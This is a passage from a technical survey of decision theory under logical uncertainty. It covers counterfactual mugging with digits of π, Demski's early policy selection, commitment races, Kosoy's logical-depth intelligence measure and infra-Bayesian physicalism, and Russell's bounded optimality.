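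An agent can imagine making its plan before a coin is tossed, but the digit was always fixed, and an agent with enough computing power may have known it from the start. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers the problem from the programmer's side. If you think today that the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, you would want your program to pay later, even if someone showed it a proof that the digit was odd. The program would then need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical claims. It would have to keep paying even when the answer looked as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

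The predictor's calculation is also hard to define. When the digit is even, he must work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been odd, which is a logical counterfactual. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* proposes that he edit the agent's code. For example, suppose the agent's program calculates the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8, and pays only if the result is odd. Run normally, the program never pays. The predictor replaces the part that calculates the digit with "odd" and runs the edited program, which pays. He therefore gives the agent 10,000 dollars.

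This works if the program calculates the digit in one clearly marked place. If the calculation is spread through the code or disguised, the predictor may miss it. Two agents that behave identically in every real situation could then get different rewards because the calculation is easier to find in one agent's code.

Some readers who discussed the proposal doubted that such counterfactuals have a definite answer. One asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Ordinary long multiplication gives 38, but someone who multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3 and might still get 39. *Counterfactuals thick and thin* observes that for ordinary events a causal model shows which counterfactual is correct, and that we have no equivalent for logical uncertainty. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports an attempt to grade even inconsistent theories by how many consistency conditions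 they satisfy. The attempt ran into problems when used to work out what an agent would do if a digit of π were different.

Another suggestion, from the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is to compare the lengths of proofs. If "the digit is odd, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is odd, so the agent refuses", the predictor should conclude that the agent would have paid. Both sentences are true when the digit is even, but the first may follow directly from the agent's code, while proving the second may require calculating the digit. A critic asked why an agent should lose its reward just because the digit is easy to calculate. The reply was that a logical coin perhaps has to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent, since nobody would have agreed in advance to a bet on whether 1 equals 1.

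The predictor could instead ask what the agent would do if he told it that the digit was odd. This question has a definite answer, because he can run the agent with that message as its input. But an agent with enough computing power could check the message and pay only if it is false, so it would never pay in reality. If the predictor tests only the agent's reaction to the false message, the agent collects 10,000 dollars whenever the digit is even. This policy is therefore worth 5,000 dollars, only 50 more than always paying. If there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the predictor detects the policy and withholds the money, always paying is better.

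Another version of the problem needs no false message. While nobody can yet calculate the digit, the predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will pay if the digit is odd. Later, when everybody can calculate it, he gives the agent 10,000 dollars with probability p if it is even, and asks for 100 dollars if it is odd. The expected gain is still 4,950 dollars for an agent that he correctly expects to pay, and zero for one that he correctly expects to refuse. So the problem remains despite the doubts about logical counterfactuals, and the agent does better if its later calculation doesn't change its decision to pay.

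### Choosing a policy before thinking further

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) identify policy selection and logical counterfactuals as promising ideas for further research. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) uses policy selection to avoid much of the need for logical counterfactuals. His agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows the policy.

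Suppose the inductor runs for n days in total and the agent chooses its policy on day f(n). Demski suggests the logarithm of n as one possible choice for f(n). If n is a million, the agent chooses on about day 14. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's final prices as input and outputs an action. It can be as simple as "take one box", or it can tell the agent to take whichever action has the highest expected utility according to those prices. An agent that chooses early can therefore still use what it learns later. If someone offers a dollar for the correct parity of the digit, the agent can choose the policy "calculate it and give the answer".

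In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor is the same inductor stopped at an intermediate day. The agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work out which one it chose, so the prediction depends on the policy, and the agent doesn't know the prediction when it chooses. Suppose the predictor puts in the box a million dollars times the probability that the agent will one-box. Each percentage point of two-boxing then costs the agent 10,000 dollars and earns it 10 dollars, so it one-boxes every time. If the predictor instead puts in the full million whenever that probability is at least 95 per cent, the agent can one-box just over 95 per cent of the time and earn about 1,000,050 dollars on average.

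The agent also pays in the digit problem if the digit is too hard for the inductor to calculate by day f(n). It learns to take the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem because it occasionally tries other policies.

Demski's method handles a blackmail problem that misleads agents that condition on everything they know. There is a 1 per cent chance that a disaster costing a million dollars has already happened. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter demanding 1,000 dollars if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent that has received the letter may see paying as good evidence that there was no disaster, but paying doesn't make the disaster less likely. The expected loss is 10,000 dollars with a policy of refusing and 10,990 with a policy of paying, because an agent that pays also hands over 1,000 dollars in the 99 per cent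 of cases without a disaster. An agent that compares the two policies before any letter arrives therefore refuses to pay.

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", although he thinks it solves more problems cleanly than any other trick he knows of. The method doesn't solve Troll Bridge, because however slowly f(n) grows, the agent eventually has enough time to find the proof that crossing is bad, and from then on it avoids the bridge.

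### How early to choose

The method doesn't specify f. If the agent chooses too early, it relies on poor beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be absurd. If f(n) is the logarithm of n, an agent that wants to think for 100 days before choosing needs n to be about 10^43. But if f grows faster, then before choosing, the agent learns more of the predictions and digits it would do better to ignore. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously to be willing to pay over digits that are easier to calculate.

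The right moment also depends on the problem. In one of Demski's examples, someone runs an agent's program only after establishing that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but never existing would be worse. While the agent doesn't know whether it exists, planting flowers is clearly the better policy. But if its axioms include a description of itself, or it starts with some sensory data, it may know that it exists before it has chosen anything. It then has no reason to plant flowers, and no choice of f can help.

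An agent sometimes benefits from calculating a little before it chooses a policy, even if a full calculation would be harmful. Suppose that in the digit problem the agent pays $1 if the digit is odd and receives $2 if it is even. A quick calculation gives a hint about the parity that is right three times out of four. Without the hint, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 on average. If the hint is "even", paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 on average. If it is "odd", paying loses $0.25 on average, so the agent should refuse. The two hints are equally likely, so an agent that looks at the hint before choosing a policy earns $0.625 on average, compared with $0.50 without it.

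This calculation assumes that the predictor keeps the hint fixed when he considers what the agent would do if the digit were odd. If he changes the hint along with the digit, he will usually imagine the agent seeing "odd" and refusing, and the agent would do better to choose its policy before looking. So even here, the best stopping time depends on details of the predictor that the agent may not know.

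A reader of Demski's paper suggests choosing f by the same method, using still earlier beliefs to decide how to use the early ones. This leaves open how early those beliefs should be. Another reader notes that mistakes in either direction can be serious, since an agent that commits too early may give up control to beings it would later realise don't exist, and one that waits too long may miss chances to cooperate.

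On logical counterfactuals, Demski also argues that the designer of a decision problem can put different agents into it and see what happens, but an agent inside the problem can't do this to itself. It can do something similar by going back to an earlier state of its beliefs, which left open which of several policies it would turn out to have. Different earlier states give different answers, and he doesn't think any one of them is the correct one.

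### Keeping some of the later knowledge

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tries to make an inductor learn counterfactuals directly. Each trader receives a possible action as input and bets on what the world would be like if the agent took it. The method scores traders only on the actions the agent actually took, so their bets about other actions go untested. Benson-Tilsen expects the method to suffer from the same kind of spurious beliefs as the agent that takes the five dollars.

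In another proposal, the agent's early beliefs determine whether it will experiment and which action it will try, so Newcomb's predictor can foresee the experiment. When the agent tries two-boxing, the predictor leaves the large box empty and the agent gets 1,000 dollars. When it tries one-boxing, it gets a million. The agent uses these results to estimate the value of an action it isn't going to take. Unpredictable experiments would always make two-boxing look 1,000 dollars better, just as they favoured the ten in Garrabrant's example with the bonus.

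However, early beliefs also leave out harmless information. Suppose the agent gets an extra million dollars for two-boxing if a mathematical claim X is true. The agent eventually learns whether X is true, but the predictor and the agent's early beliefs both give X a probability of one half. The best policy is to two-box only if X is true. The predictor then expects one-boxing with probability one half and puts $500,000 in the box.

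Now suppose X is false. One-boxing pays 500,000 dollars. To estimate the value of two-boxing, the agent uses its early beliefs, under which the box would be empty but the agent would have an even chance of the extra million. This comes to 1,000 + 500,000 = 501,000 dollars, so the agent takes both boxes. It already knows that X is false, and using this fact would lower its estimate for two-boxing to 1,000 dollars.

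The agent therefore needs to use what it has learned about X without using what it has learned about its own choice. The proposal uses an idea from differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one person in it. If X gives no information about which action an experiment would try, the agent can use its latest beliefs about X directly. Otherwise, it adds just enough random noise to X to hide the action and uses the noisy version.

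The proposal's author later found major flaws in it. The original formula incorrectly measured the information in the noisy version, and the proposal relied heavily on someone choosing a suitable X in advance. Someone must also specify how early the agent's early beliefs should be, so the problem of choosing a stopping time remains. And because the agent chooses individual actions rather than policies, it doesn't pay in the digit problem.

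The argument for UDT 1.01, a later version of UDT, starts from the size of a complete policy. An agent that will make 20 yes-or-no observations needs a table of about a million rows to list its response to every possible sequence. To fill in the table, it must also estimate things like how an action in one row affects its prospects in another. The agent also learns these estimates. If it tried to plan its response to every possible estimate, the table would become vastly larger and would require further estimates to fill in.

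UDT 1.01 therefore treats some observations as plannable and lets the agent react to the rest as they come. It is meant to do at least as well as any plan fixed in advance that uses only the plannable observations. Its designer proved that, under strong assumptions, adding a little UDT 1.01 to any mixture of methods an agent is using helps at least as much as adding a little of any other method. But an attempt to plug a logical inductor directly into UDT 1.01 didn't work.

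### Whether the problem only moves

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no refinement of this kind will remove the trade-off. He and Demski had built a framework on logical inductors in the hope of combining learning with the benefits of commitment, but it left open which information the agent should act on, which he calls a "free parameter". The agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on everything it has learned, others can exploit it just as before, and if not, the agent had to make the decision in advance.

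Soto is mainly concerned with bargaining between superintelligent AI systems, where he thinks situations like the digit problem would be common. He uses the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can insist or yield. Suppose that if one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both insist, each loses 10. A player who can see that the other will insist does best by yielding, and if the other knows this, he will insist.

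She may therefore want to commit to insisting before she finds out what he will do, or even before she thinks about it. Suppose she starts out 95 per cent sure that he will yield. Insisting then has an expected value of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, and yielding has an expected value of 1.95, so committing early is the best policy by her initial beliefs. If he has the same beliefs about her, he commits too, and each loses 10. Soto calls this a commitment race.

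Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on decision theory, replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that the agent can learn, but replies that its past self still had to decide which facts should affect its actions. No rule for deciding this works for all initial beliefs, and agents with different initial beliefs may commit to incompatible policies. He also reports unpublished results on updateless policies that do well in the long run, but the results assume that there isn't too much information that would be harmful to learn.

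Another reader suggests drawing the line between calculation and observation. The agent would act on everything it calculates but choose its policy as if it had observed nothing. It would still pay after an ordinary coin toss, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would refuse to pay in the digit problem, which the reader accepts because such problems seem rare. It would also take both boxes in Drescher's problem, since it learns the prediction by calculation. Soto replies that philosophers have long doubted whether calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and that other agents may not draw the same line and may exploit an agent that does.

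The reader adds that if problems like the digit problem did become common, the agent could commit itself to paying, for example by building another agent that would pay. Soto answers that the agent would have to make this commitment before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be bad.

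## Kosoy's measure, which reasons as far as it can without ruling out the agent's choice

Demski's two-stage agent has to stop calculating before it chooses a policy, and nobody has found a general rule for when it should stop. An outside evaluator faces a similar question. To judge how good an agent's choice was, she has to ask what would have followed from the alternatives, and she can't sensibly ask this once she has proved that the agent won't take them. In February 2014 Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, proposed a stopping rule in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*. The evaluator reasons about the agent for as long as she can without ruling out the choice she is evaluating.

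### Scoring an agent from outside the world

Kosoy wanted to improve on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in 2007. In their measure, an agent π exchanges actions and observations with an environment μ and receives rewards. Its score is

I(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments therefore count for more. If there were only two environments, of 3 and 5 bits, an agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would score 0.1125. An agent with the two results reversed would score 0.075.

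AIXI has the highest possible score. In an earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy lists several faults in the measure. It sets no limit on the computation an agent may use. It also assumes that nothing in the environment, not even an anvil falling on the agent, can change how the agent responds to what it observes. Since the reward depends only on actions and observations, an agent could score well by tampering with its own sensors.

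She also objects that an evaluator could not feasibly simulate the environments in the sum, because a short program can run for an extremely long time. Yet natural selection produced human intelligence with limited resources, so she thinks a limited process should be able to test intelligence.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already put the agent inside the world, as part of the starting state of a random process. Kosoy found this too general without restrictions on the process. Putting the agent inside the world also raises a new difficulty if the world is deterministic, because its history already settles which program the agent runs. Asking how well a different program would have done then means supposing something false about a calculation.

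### Coin tosses without short contradictions

Kosoy's method begins with an idea of Benja Fallenstein's. We choose a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, and toss a fair coin for every sentence in its language, with heads for true and tails for false. The resulting truth assignment will almost certainly contain contradictions, such as making both "N is prime" and "N is not prime" true. We then choose a number D, the depth of analysis, and look for contradictions of at most D symbols. If we find one, we toss all the coins again, and repeat until there are none.

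The probability of a sentence s at depth D is the chance that the final assignment makes s true. If P_0 is the probability under plain coin tosses, then

P_D(s) = P_0(s given no contradiction of length D or less).

At depth zero every sentence has probability one half. As D grows, each theorem's probability eventually reaches 1, and that of each sentence the system refutes eventually reaches 0. A sentence with more than D symbols stays at one half, because it can't appear in a short enough contradiction.

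Only finitely many sentences can appear in contradictions of length D, so for a fixed D a computer could in principle find P_D by counting assignments. With an alphabet of 10 symbols and a depth of 6, there are about 1.1 million strings. Even if only one in a thousand were a sentence, there would be more than 10^300 assignments to count.

Depth limits the width of a proof more than its length. Suppose a proof has a million short lines. An assignment that accepts the axioms but rejects the conclusion must contradict itself at some line, and that contradiction is short. So the conclusion has probability 1 at a fairly small depth, however many lines lead up to it. Kosoy therefore compares the depth D to the memory a calculation needs, though she had not made this exact. By this standard, a program that runs for a billion steps in a tiny memory is easier to predict than one that runs briefly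 but uses a lot of memory. Lloyd's deadline, by contrast, limited the number of steps.

Expected values need one more definition, because utility is a number and not a sentence. Let X be a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each of its digits gives a sentence, "the k-th digit of X is 1", and the expected value is

E_D(X) = Σ 2^(−k) × P_D(the k-th digit of X is 1).

If the evaluator has worked out that X begins 0.101 but knows nothing about the later digits, she gets 0.5 + 0 + 0.125 for the first three digits and 0.0625 for the rest, for a total of 0.6875. A reader asked why Kosoy didn't multiply each possible value by its probability and add the results. Kosoy answered that there are infinitely many long fractions, and a sentence such as "X equals this fraction" has probability one half whenever it is too long to check, so the sum would be infinite.

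### The last depth before the choice becomes impossible

A small example shows how the probabilities change as the evaluator reasons. Let a be the sentence "the agent does c", b be "utility is high", and the third sentence be "a implies b". Flipping a coin to decide whether each sentence is true or false gives eight equally likely assignments.

| What the evaluator has noticed | Assignments left | P(a) | P(b given a) |
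|---|---|---|---|
| No contradictions | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What "implies" means | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A proof of "a implies b" | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A proof of "not a" | 2 | 0 | undefined |

In the second row, the truth of a and b determines whether a implies b, so four assignments remain. The proof in the third row removes the assignment in which a is true and b is false. In the last row, a is false in both remaining assignments, so the evaluator can't condition on a.

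The probability of a falls from 1/2 to 1/3 in the third row because the proof removes one of the two cases in which the agent does c. Nothing suggests that the agent has become less likely to do c, so the new probability is a poor forecast of its behaviour. This does no harm here, because Kosoy uses the probability of a choice only to check that it is above zero.

For a decision program A, a choice c and a utility U, she defines the value of c at depth D as

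V_D(c, A; U) = E_D(U given "A produces c").

This exists only if "A produces c" has positive probability at that depth. She then defines

D(c, A) = the greatest D for which P_D("A produces c") is above 0,

and the value of c is its value at depth D(c, A). In the table, the evaluator would stop at the third row and value c as a choice that leads to high utility. One row earlier she would not yet know this.

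The method works best when the consequences of a choice are easy to prove and the choice itself is hard to predict. Kosoy's example is a simple version of Newcomb's problem. A short argument from the code of the world shows that if the agent takes one box, that box is full. Predicting which action the agent's program produces takes far deeper reasoning. The evaluator therefore finds the consequences of both actions before she can rule either out, and gives one-boxing the higher value.

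In the earlier post, Kosoy tried to find such a stopping point by limiting time. She imagined two programs that each receive a full description of the world and predict utility as accurately as they can in T steps. One of them also receives the agent's program. This extra information doesn't help when T is very small, because neither program has time to use what it receives, or when T is very large, because the other program can work out the agent's program for itself. It helps most at some time in between, which she called T*. The later measure replaces T* with the greatest possible depth.

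A large D(c, A) doesn't mean that the agent is good, because it is also hard to rule out any move for a program that plays pseudo-random chess.

### From a choice to a whole agent

Kosoy scores an agent by treating its program as a choice that someone or something else makes, such as what to program into a robot. A program's score is the value of choosing it. The evaluator needs a set of hypotheses about the world, which Kosoy weights by a modified Solomonoff prior.

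She starts from an innate model N, a rough description of the world that includes the agent. It might contain only the rules of the agent's computer and leave its sensors free to receive anything. A hypothesis H has the weight

2^(−L(H)) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

where L(H) is its length in bits, t(H) is the time for which it agrees with N, and t is a constant that expresses how long the evaluator expects N to hold. If t is 1,000 steps, a hypothesis that breaks the rules of N after 10 steps has a second factor of about 0.01. One that keeps to them for 5,000 steps has a factor of about 0.99.

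The score of a program Q0 is then

I(Q0) = E_QS( E_max( U(Y(H)) given "Q(Y(H)) = Q0" ) ).

Y(H) is the history of the world according to H, and U gives the utility of that history. Q extracts the agent's program from the history, for example from the initial memory of the agent's computer. E_max is the logical expected value at the greatest depth that leaves "Q(Y(H)) = Q0" possible. E_QS is the average over hypotheses, using the weights above.

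Because every hypothesis counts towards every program's score, a program gets no credit for occurring in a world where utility is high anyway. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one describing a rich world and the other a poor world. Utility is 0.9 in the rich world and 0.1 in the poor one, whatever program the agent runs. The rich world produces Q0, and the poor world produces a different program. An average over only the worlds that produce Q0 would give Q0 a score of 0.9, but Kosoy's formula averages over both worlds and gives both programs 0.5. She rejects the simpler average because it repeats the mistake that critics find in evidential decision theory.

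The formula also meets some of her objections to Legg and Hutter. Utility can depend on anything in the world that N describes, so the agent doesn't automatically gain by tampering with a sensor. The agent's calculations are part of the world's history, so slow thinking can reduce utility. For the same reason, she could not give a simple description of the best program like the one Hutter gave with AIXI. To measure intelligence without choosing a utility function, she would let the agent read one from a storage device whose contents N does not specify.

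Raising the constant t suppresses short, false hypotheses only up to a point. One reader worried about a very short hypothesis, such as a world whose states are just 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which breaks the rules of N almost at once. Kosoy replied that a large enough t suppresses such hypotheses. But a real computer also breaks down eventually, so once t is much longer than the computer's life, both hypotheses lose weight at the same rate, and raising t further doesn't change the ratio between them. If the computer lasts a billion steps and the short hypothesis agrees with N for one step, the true hypothesis gains a factor of at most a billion, which offsets only about 30 extra bits of length.

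### Whether the last depth is a good place to stop

The first commenter on the 2014 post asked whether stopping just short of a proof of the agent's action has desirable properties. The commenter saw this approach as a solution to the five-and-ten problem but suspected that it might create other problems. Kosoy answered that it gives the right values in simple examples. If each action has a fixed payoff, and those payoffs have short binary expansions, the approach assigns each action its actual payoff.

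The method blocks the empty implications that misled the proof-searching agent. Suppose the evaluator has proved that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10 dollars. If the evaluator also proved that the agent gets nothing if it takes the ten, the two results together would imply that the agent doesn't take the ten. So "it takes the ten" becomes impossible at roughly the depth where "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" becomes certain, and the evaluator has already stopped by then.

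This protection works only if the evaluator finds the true payoff before she rules out the option. Suppose that 40 dollars has a utility of 1, so the five is worth 0.125 and the ten 0.25. Suppose also that the last line of the agent's program always makes it take the five, and that the world's code is very hard to analyse. The evaluator can then rule out the agent taking the ten almost immediately, before she has learned any digit of the ten's utility. She still treats each binary digit as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she values the ten at about 0.5, the utility of 20 dollars. She would give it the same value if it were a blank piece of paper. When an agent is very predictable, the values of the options it rejects may therefore be unrelated to what those options are worth.

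Some misleading implications also have short proofs that do not rely on the condition being false. For example, an agent might take an umbrella only if a large number N is prime, while a lottery pays the agent if N is prime, whether or not it takes the umbrella. N is composite, but proving this takes more depth than the evaluator's other arguments. She can quickly prove that if the agent takes the umbrella, N is prime and the lottery pays. So she values taking the umbrella at the amount of the prize and leaving it at home at nothing.

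The evaluator reasons here as it would in Newcomb's problem, where one calculation also determines both the agent's action and the payoff. Most people would object that the umbrella has no effect on the lottery. The cases do differ, because the predictor's calculation in Newcomb's problem is about the agent, while here the agent's action depends on a fact about N. But the coin tosses can't distinguish them, because they record only which sentences can be true together.

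Using different depths for different choices raises a separate problem. If the agent does c, a consistent system never refutes "A produces c", so D(c, A) is infinite, while the rejected options have finite depths. For infinite D, Kosoy takes the limit as D grows, which gives the true utility if its digits are computable. Suppose an agent chooses between two identical tickets, each of which pays 1 if a very distant digit of π is odd. It takes the first, and the digit is even. The first ticket is evaluated at unlimited depth, so its value is 0. If the evaluator can rule out the second choice before working out the digit, the second ticket has a value of 0.5, so the agent appears to have made a mistake even though the tickets are the same.

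An evaluator could avoid this by judging both tickets at the smaller depth, where each has a value of 0.5. That comparison is fairer, but she would have to ignore some of what she knows about the first ticket. The same problem affects the scores of whole agents, because under each hypothesis the program that the world really produces has infinite depth and the others usually don't.

### Undecidable sentences and self-trust

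Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, and readers disagreed about whether the probabilities of these sentences converge as D increases. One reader argued that they can't. Suppose X starts with probability one half, and Y is a new sentence not yet used in the reasoning. The claims "Y", "Y implies X" and "not X" can't all be true. Removing the assignments in which all three are true eliminates a quarter of the cases where X is false and none where it is true, which raises the probability of X to 4/7. There is always another such Y, so the probability would keep jumping.

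The reply was that every such contradiction has a mirror image, made from "Y implies not X" and "X". If the axioms don't mention X, the two kinds at least approximately cancel at each depth, and the probability of X stays near one half. Neither side had a proof. Kosoy pointed out that the question doesn't affect her measure if the utility function is computable.

An agent that reasons in a system such as Peano arithmetic can't prove that the system is sound, which limits how far it can trust its own reasoning. Kosoy therefore accepted that an agent might be unable to take full advantage of the system the measure uses to evaluate it. She guessed that if a system proves each case of a general claim separately, the probability of the general claim will approach 1 even when the claim itself has no proof. The system's consistency is such a claim, since a program can check whether each possible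 proof ends in a contradiction. A reader replied with Will Sawin's result that if the probabilities of all true claims of this form approach 1, the probabilities of some true claims of the more complicated form "for every number there is another with some property" must approach 0.

The measure is also uncomputable, like Legg and Hutter's. Kosoy told a reader who wanted a limit on proofs that a real agent could meet that she was defining a function that evaluates agents, not an agent. That is a fair reply, but the measure still doesn't meet her own earlier demand that a process with limited resources should be able to test for intelligence.

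### Weighting short proofs

Two weeks later, in March 2014, Kosoy replaced the measure because of problems with N and t. It was hard to say what t should be, and starting from a model of the world conflicted with the principle that an updateless agent shouldn't update at all. The measure also dealt badly with a predictor in a world where the agent doesn't exist, because N includes the agent's existence. And an agent that found even a small early violation of N would lose all grounds for trusting its own mind. For example, if N described the agent as a human brain down to its elementary particles, and the agent learned that it was a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules, it could no longer rely on its own reasoning.

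The new version uses two worlds. In the ideal world, the agent's hardware always works as N requires. The physical world can be any computable world, with an ordinary Solomonoff prior, and it can contain an anvil that breaks the agent. The program comes from the ideal world and its utility from the physical world. Nothing passes between the two worlds, so their only connection is what the evaluator can prove about one from the other. If the physical world contains computers that arise by a similar process, she can learn something about their programs by supposing something about the ideal program.

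Kosoy gave no separate reason for changing the treatment of logical uncertainty, but the change removed the depth. Following Slepnev's suggestion, she considers proofs of two sentences for each digit of the utility, "if the ideal world produces program q, the digit is 1" and "if the ideal world produces program q, the digit is 0". The probability that the digit is 1 is the chance that a random string of bits proves the first sentence, given that it proves one of the two. A random string is more likely to spell out a short proof than a long one. If the only proofs were a 20-bit proof of the first sentence and a 30-bit proof of the second, the probability would be 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999.

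With this rule the evaluator never has to stop, and the value doesn't become undefined. If the ideal world doesn't produce q, both sentences are true, and both have vacuous proofs that begin by showing that it doesn't produce q. But these proofs are long if the program is hard to predict, so they count for very little compared with a short proof of the real consequences.

The change doesn't help when the world is obscure and the agent is predictable. The shortest proofs are then the empty ones, which exist for both digits, so the value of the rejected option again comes out near one half. The identical tickets also keep their different values, because a consistent system can prove only the true digit for the ticket the agent takes, while short empty proofs support both answers for the other. The problem of self-trust also remained open, and Kosoy wrote that solving it would need a more sophisticated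 account of logical uncertainty.

### From proofs to time limits

She developed such an account over the next two years, first under the name "optimal predictor schemes". In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) starts from the view that the answer to a question is uncertain for someone who can't work it out in the time available, so it makes sense to ask for the answer's expected value. An estimator is a program that takes a question and outputs such a value. It must be efficient in the same sense as a logical inductor's traders, except that its time limit depends on the size of the question rather than on the day. It is optimal if, over questions drawn at random, no other efficient estimator has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

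Suppose the question is whether a random large number has an even number of prime factors. Always answering one half gives an average squared error of 0.25. Nobody knows a fast method that does noticeably better, and if none exists, one half is an optimal estimate. This justification differs from that of the coin tosses, which the theory assigns by default to anything unproved. Kosoy's early work with T* applied the same standard of optimality to its utility predictions, which also minimised squared error.

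An action's conditional expected utility can be estimated by dividing two other estimates: the expected utility counting only cases where the agent takes the action, and the probability that it does. If these are 0.06 and 0.1, the result is 0.6. Such conditional estimates are harder to get right because accuracy is measured on what really happens, which doesn't test estimates about actions the agent doesn't take. In 2015 Kosoy proved a sufficient condition for two optimal predictors to give nearly the same conditional estimates even where the event they condition on doesn't happen. Without such a guarantee, two equally accurate predictors could disagree about every action the agent rejects, much as different logical inductors disagree about the ten-dollar bill.

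The limit on reasoning in this theory is the same for every action and doesn't depend on the agent, so an estimator isn't guaranteed to stop before it can rule an action out. Kosoy later ensured that the agent couldn't rule out its own actions by instead giving it a kind of ignorance about itself that more calculation doesn't remove.

### Ignorance without probabilities

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) sets out the later theory, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set. If all it knows about a coin is that heads has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, it values a one-dollar bet on heads at 30 cents. The agent may have no probabilities for the output of its own program, so every output remains allowed. Kosoy holds that counterfactuals have meaning only if the agent is ignorant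 in this way about its own future behaviour.

To evaluate a policy, Kosoy and Appel keep only the possibilities in which the agent's program follows it and find the worst expected loss among them. The program has to follow the policy only on histories that the agent really lives through. If it had to do so on every input, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself that someone runs with false memories, as a predictor might in the problem with the digit of π. Kosoy and Appel reject that requirement, arguing that an agent can't learn unless it trusts its own memory.

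This requires a way to decide which calculations the physical world carries out. Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform, which is based on how far the physical world depends on a program's output. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. In 30 per cent of cases the lamp could light either way, and in 10 per cent it could stay dark either way. In the other 60 per cent it has to follow the output. The probability that the world doesn't run the program is therefore at most 0.4. The method works only if the agent is uncertain about the output. If the agent already knows it, as with 2 + 2, the theory counts the program as running everywhere.

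Kosoy and Appel also define a new measure of intelligence. Take a program G that follows the policy G*, and draw another policy π at random, with simpler policies more likely. The score is

g(G) = −log Pr(the loss of π is no greater than the loss of G*).

With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. No program can have an infinite score, so there is no physicalist counterpart of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel do expect that programs with arbitrarily high finite scores exist. A high-scoring program would use quining to obtain its own code and then search by brute force for a policy with nearly the least possible loss.

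The theory requires that an agent's loss never increase because the world runs more calculations. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must then treat death as the worst outcome and can never regret an extra copy of itself. People can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, and Kosoy called this conflict with the requirement the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove the requirement.

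Kosoy's most recent work again treats limited computation as limited running time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly picks an option and sees an outcome. Each of its hypotheses gives only a set of possible outcome distributions for each option, and an adversary picks from the set. Kosoy and Pathak compare the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. For one class of problems, they give an efficient learner whose total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as the square root of T. Several small extensions of that class are NP-hard, so no efficient learner exists for them if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe.

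A learner with a very slow method could delay calculating until its running time was small relative to the number of rounds that had passed, and its average shortfall would still fall to zero in the long run. To exclude such learners from their definition of efficiency, Kosoy and Pathak also require the total shortfall to grow more slowly than T raised to some fixed power less than 1. Logical inductors have no comparable requirement.

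The paper doesn't deal with an agent's uncertainty about its own program. In her undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy assigns logical uncertainty to a separate project on what she calls metacognitive agents, an extension of reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the best program for a given machine

In the 1990s Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a simpler standard for agents with limited computation, called bounded optimality. It takes a particular machine, considers every program that can run on it, and picks the one with the best results. In Orseau and Ring's notation, the best policy is

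π* = the π in Π^M that maximises V(π, Q).

M is the machine, Π^M is the set of policies that its programs can carry out, and V(π, Q) is the expected utility of π over a set Q of environments. If a program hasn't produced an action in time, the machine takes a default action.

Suppose a chess program has one second to choose a move. A slow program needs ten seconds to find a move worth 0.9, so the machine plays a default move worth 0.3 instead. A fast program finds a move worth 0.6 in time, so it is better on this machine, though the slow one would be better on a machine ten times as fast. Kosoy's 2014 measure would also penalise the slow program, because its delay is part of the world's history.

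Bounded optimality needs no depth of analysis. It compares programs as if someone outside the world installed each one in turn, and it treats the results as known, however long they would take to calculate. The world doesn't determine which program the machine contains, so supposing a different one creates no contradiction. The drawback is that the environment responds only to what the agent does. V(π, Q) therefore can't represent a predictor that reads the agent's code, or a process that produces both the agent and its rivals, unless the definition is changed to let the environment depend on the program.

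Bounded optimality also does not require any particular probabilities. The best program for a machine may be badly wrong about the digits of π if none of its actions depend on them.

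## An observer who can predict an agent's success but not its moves

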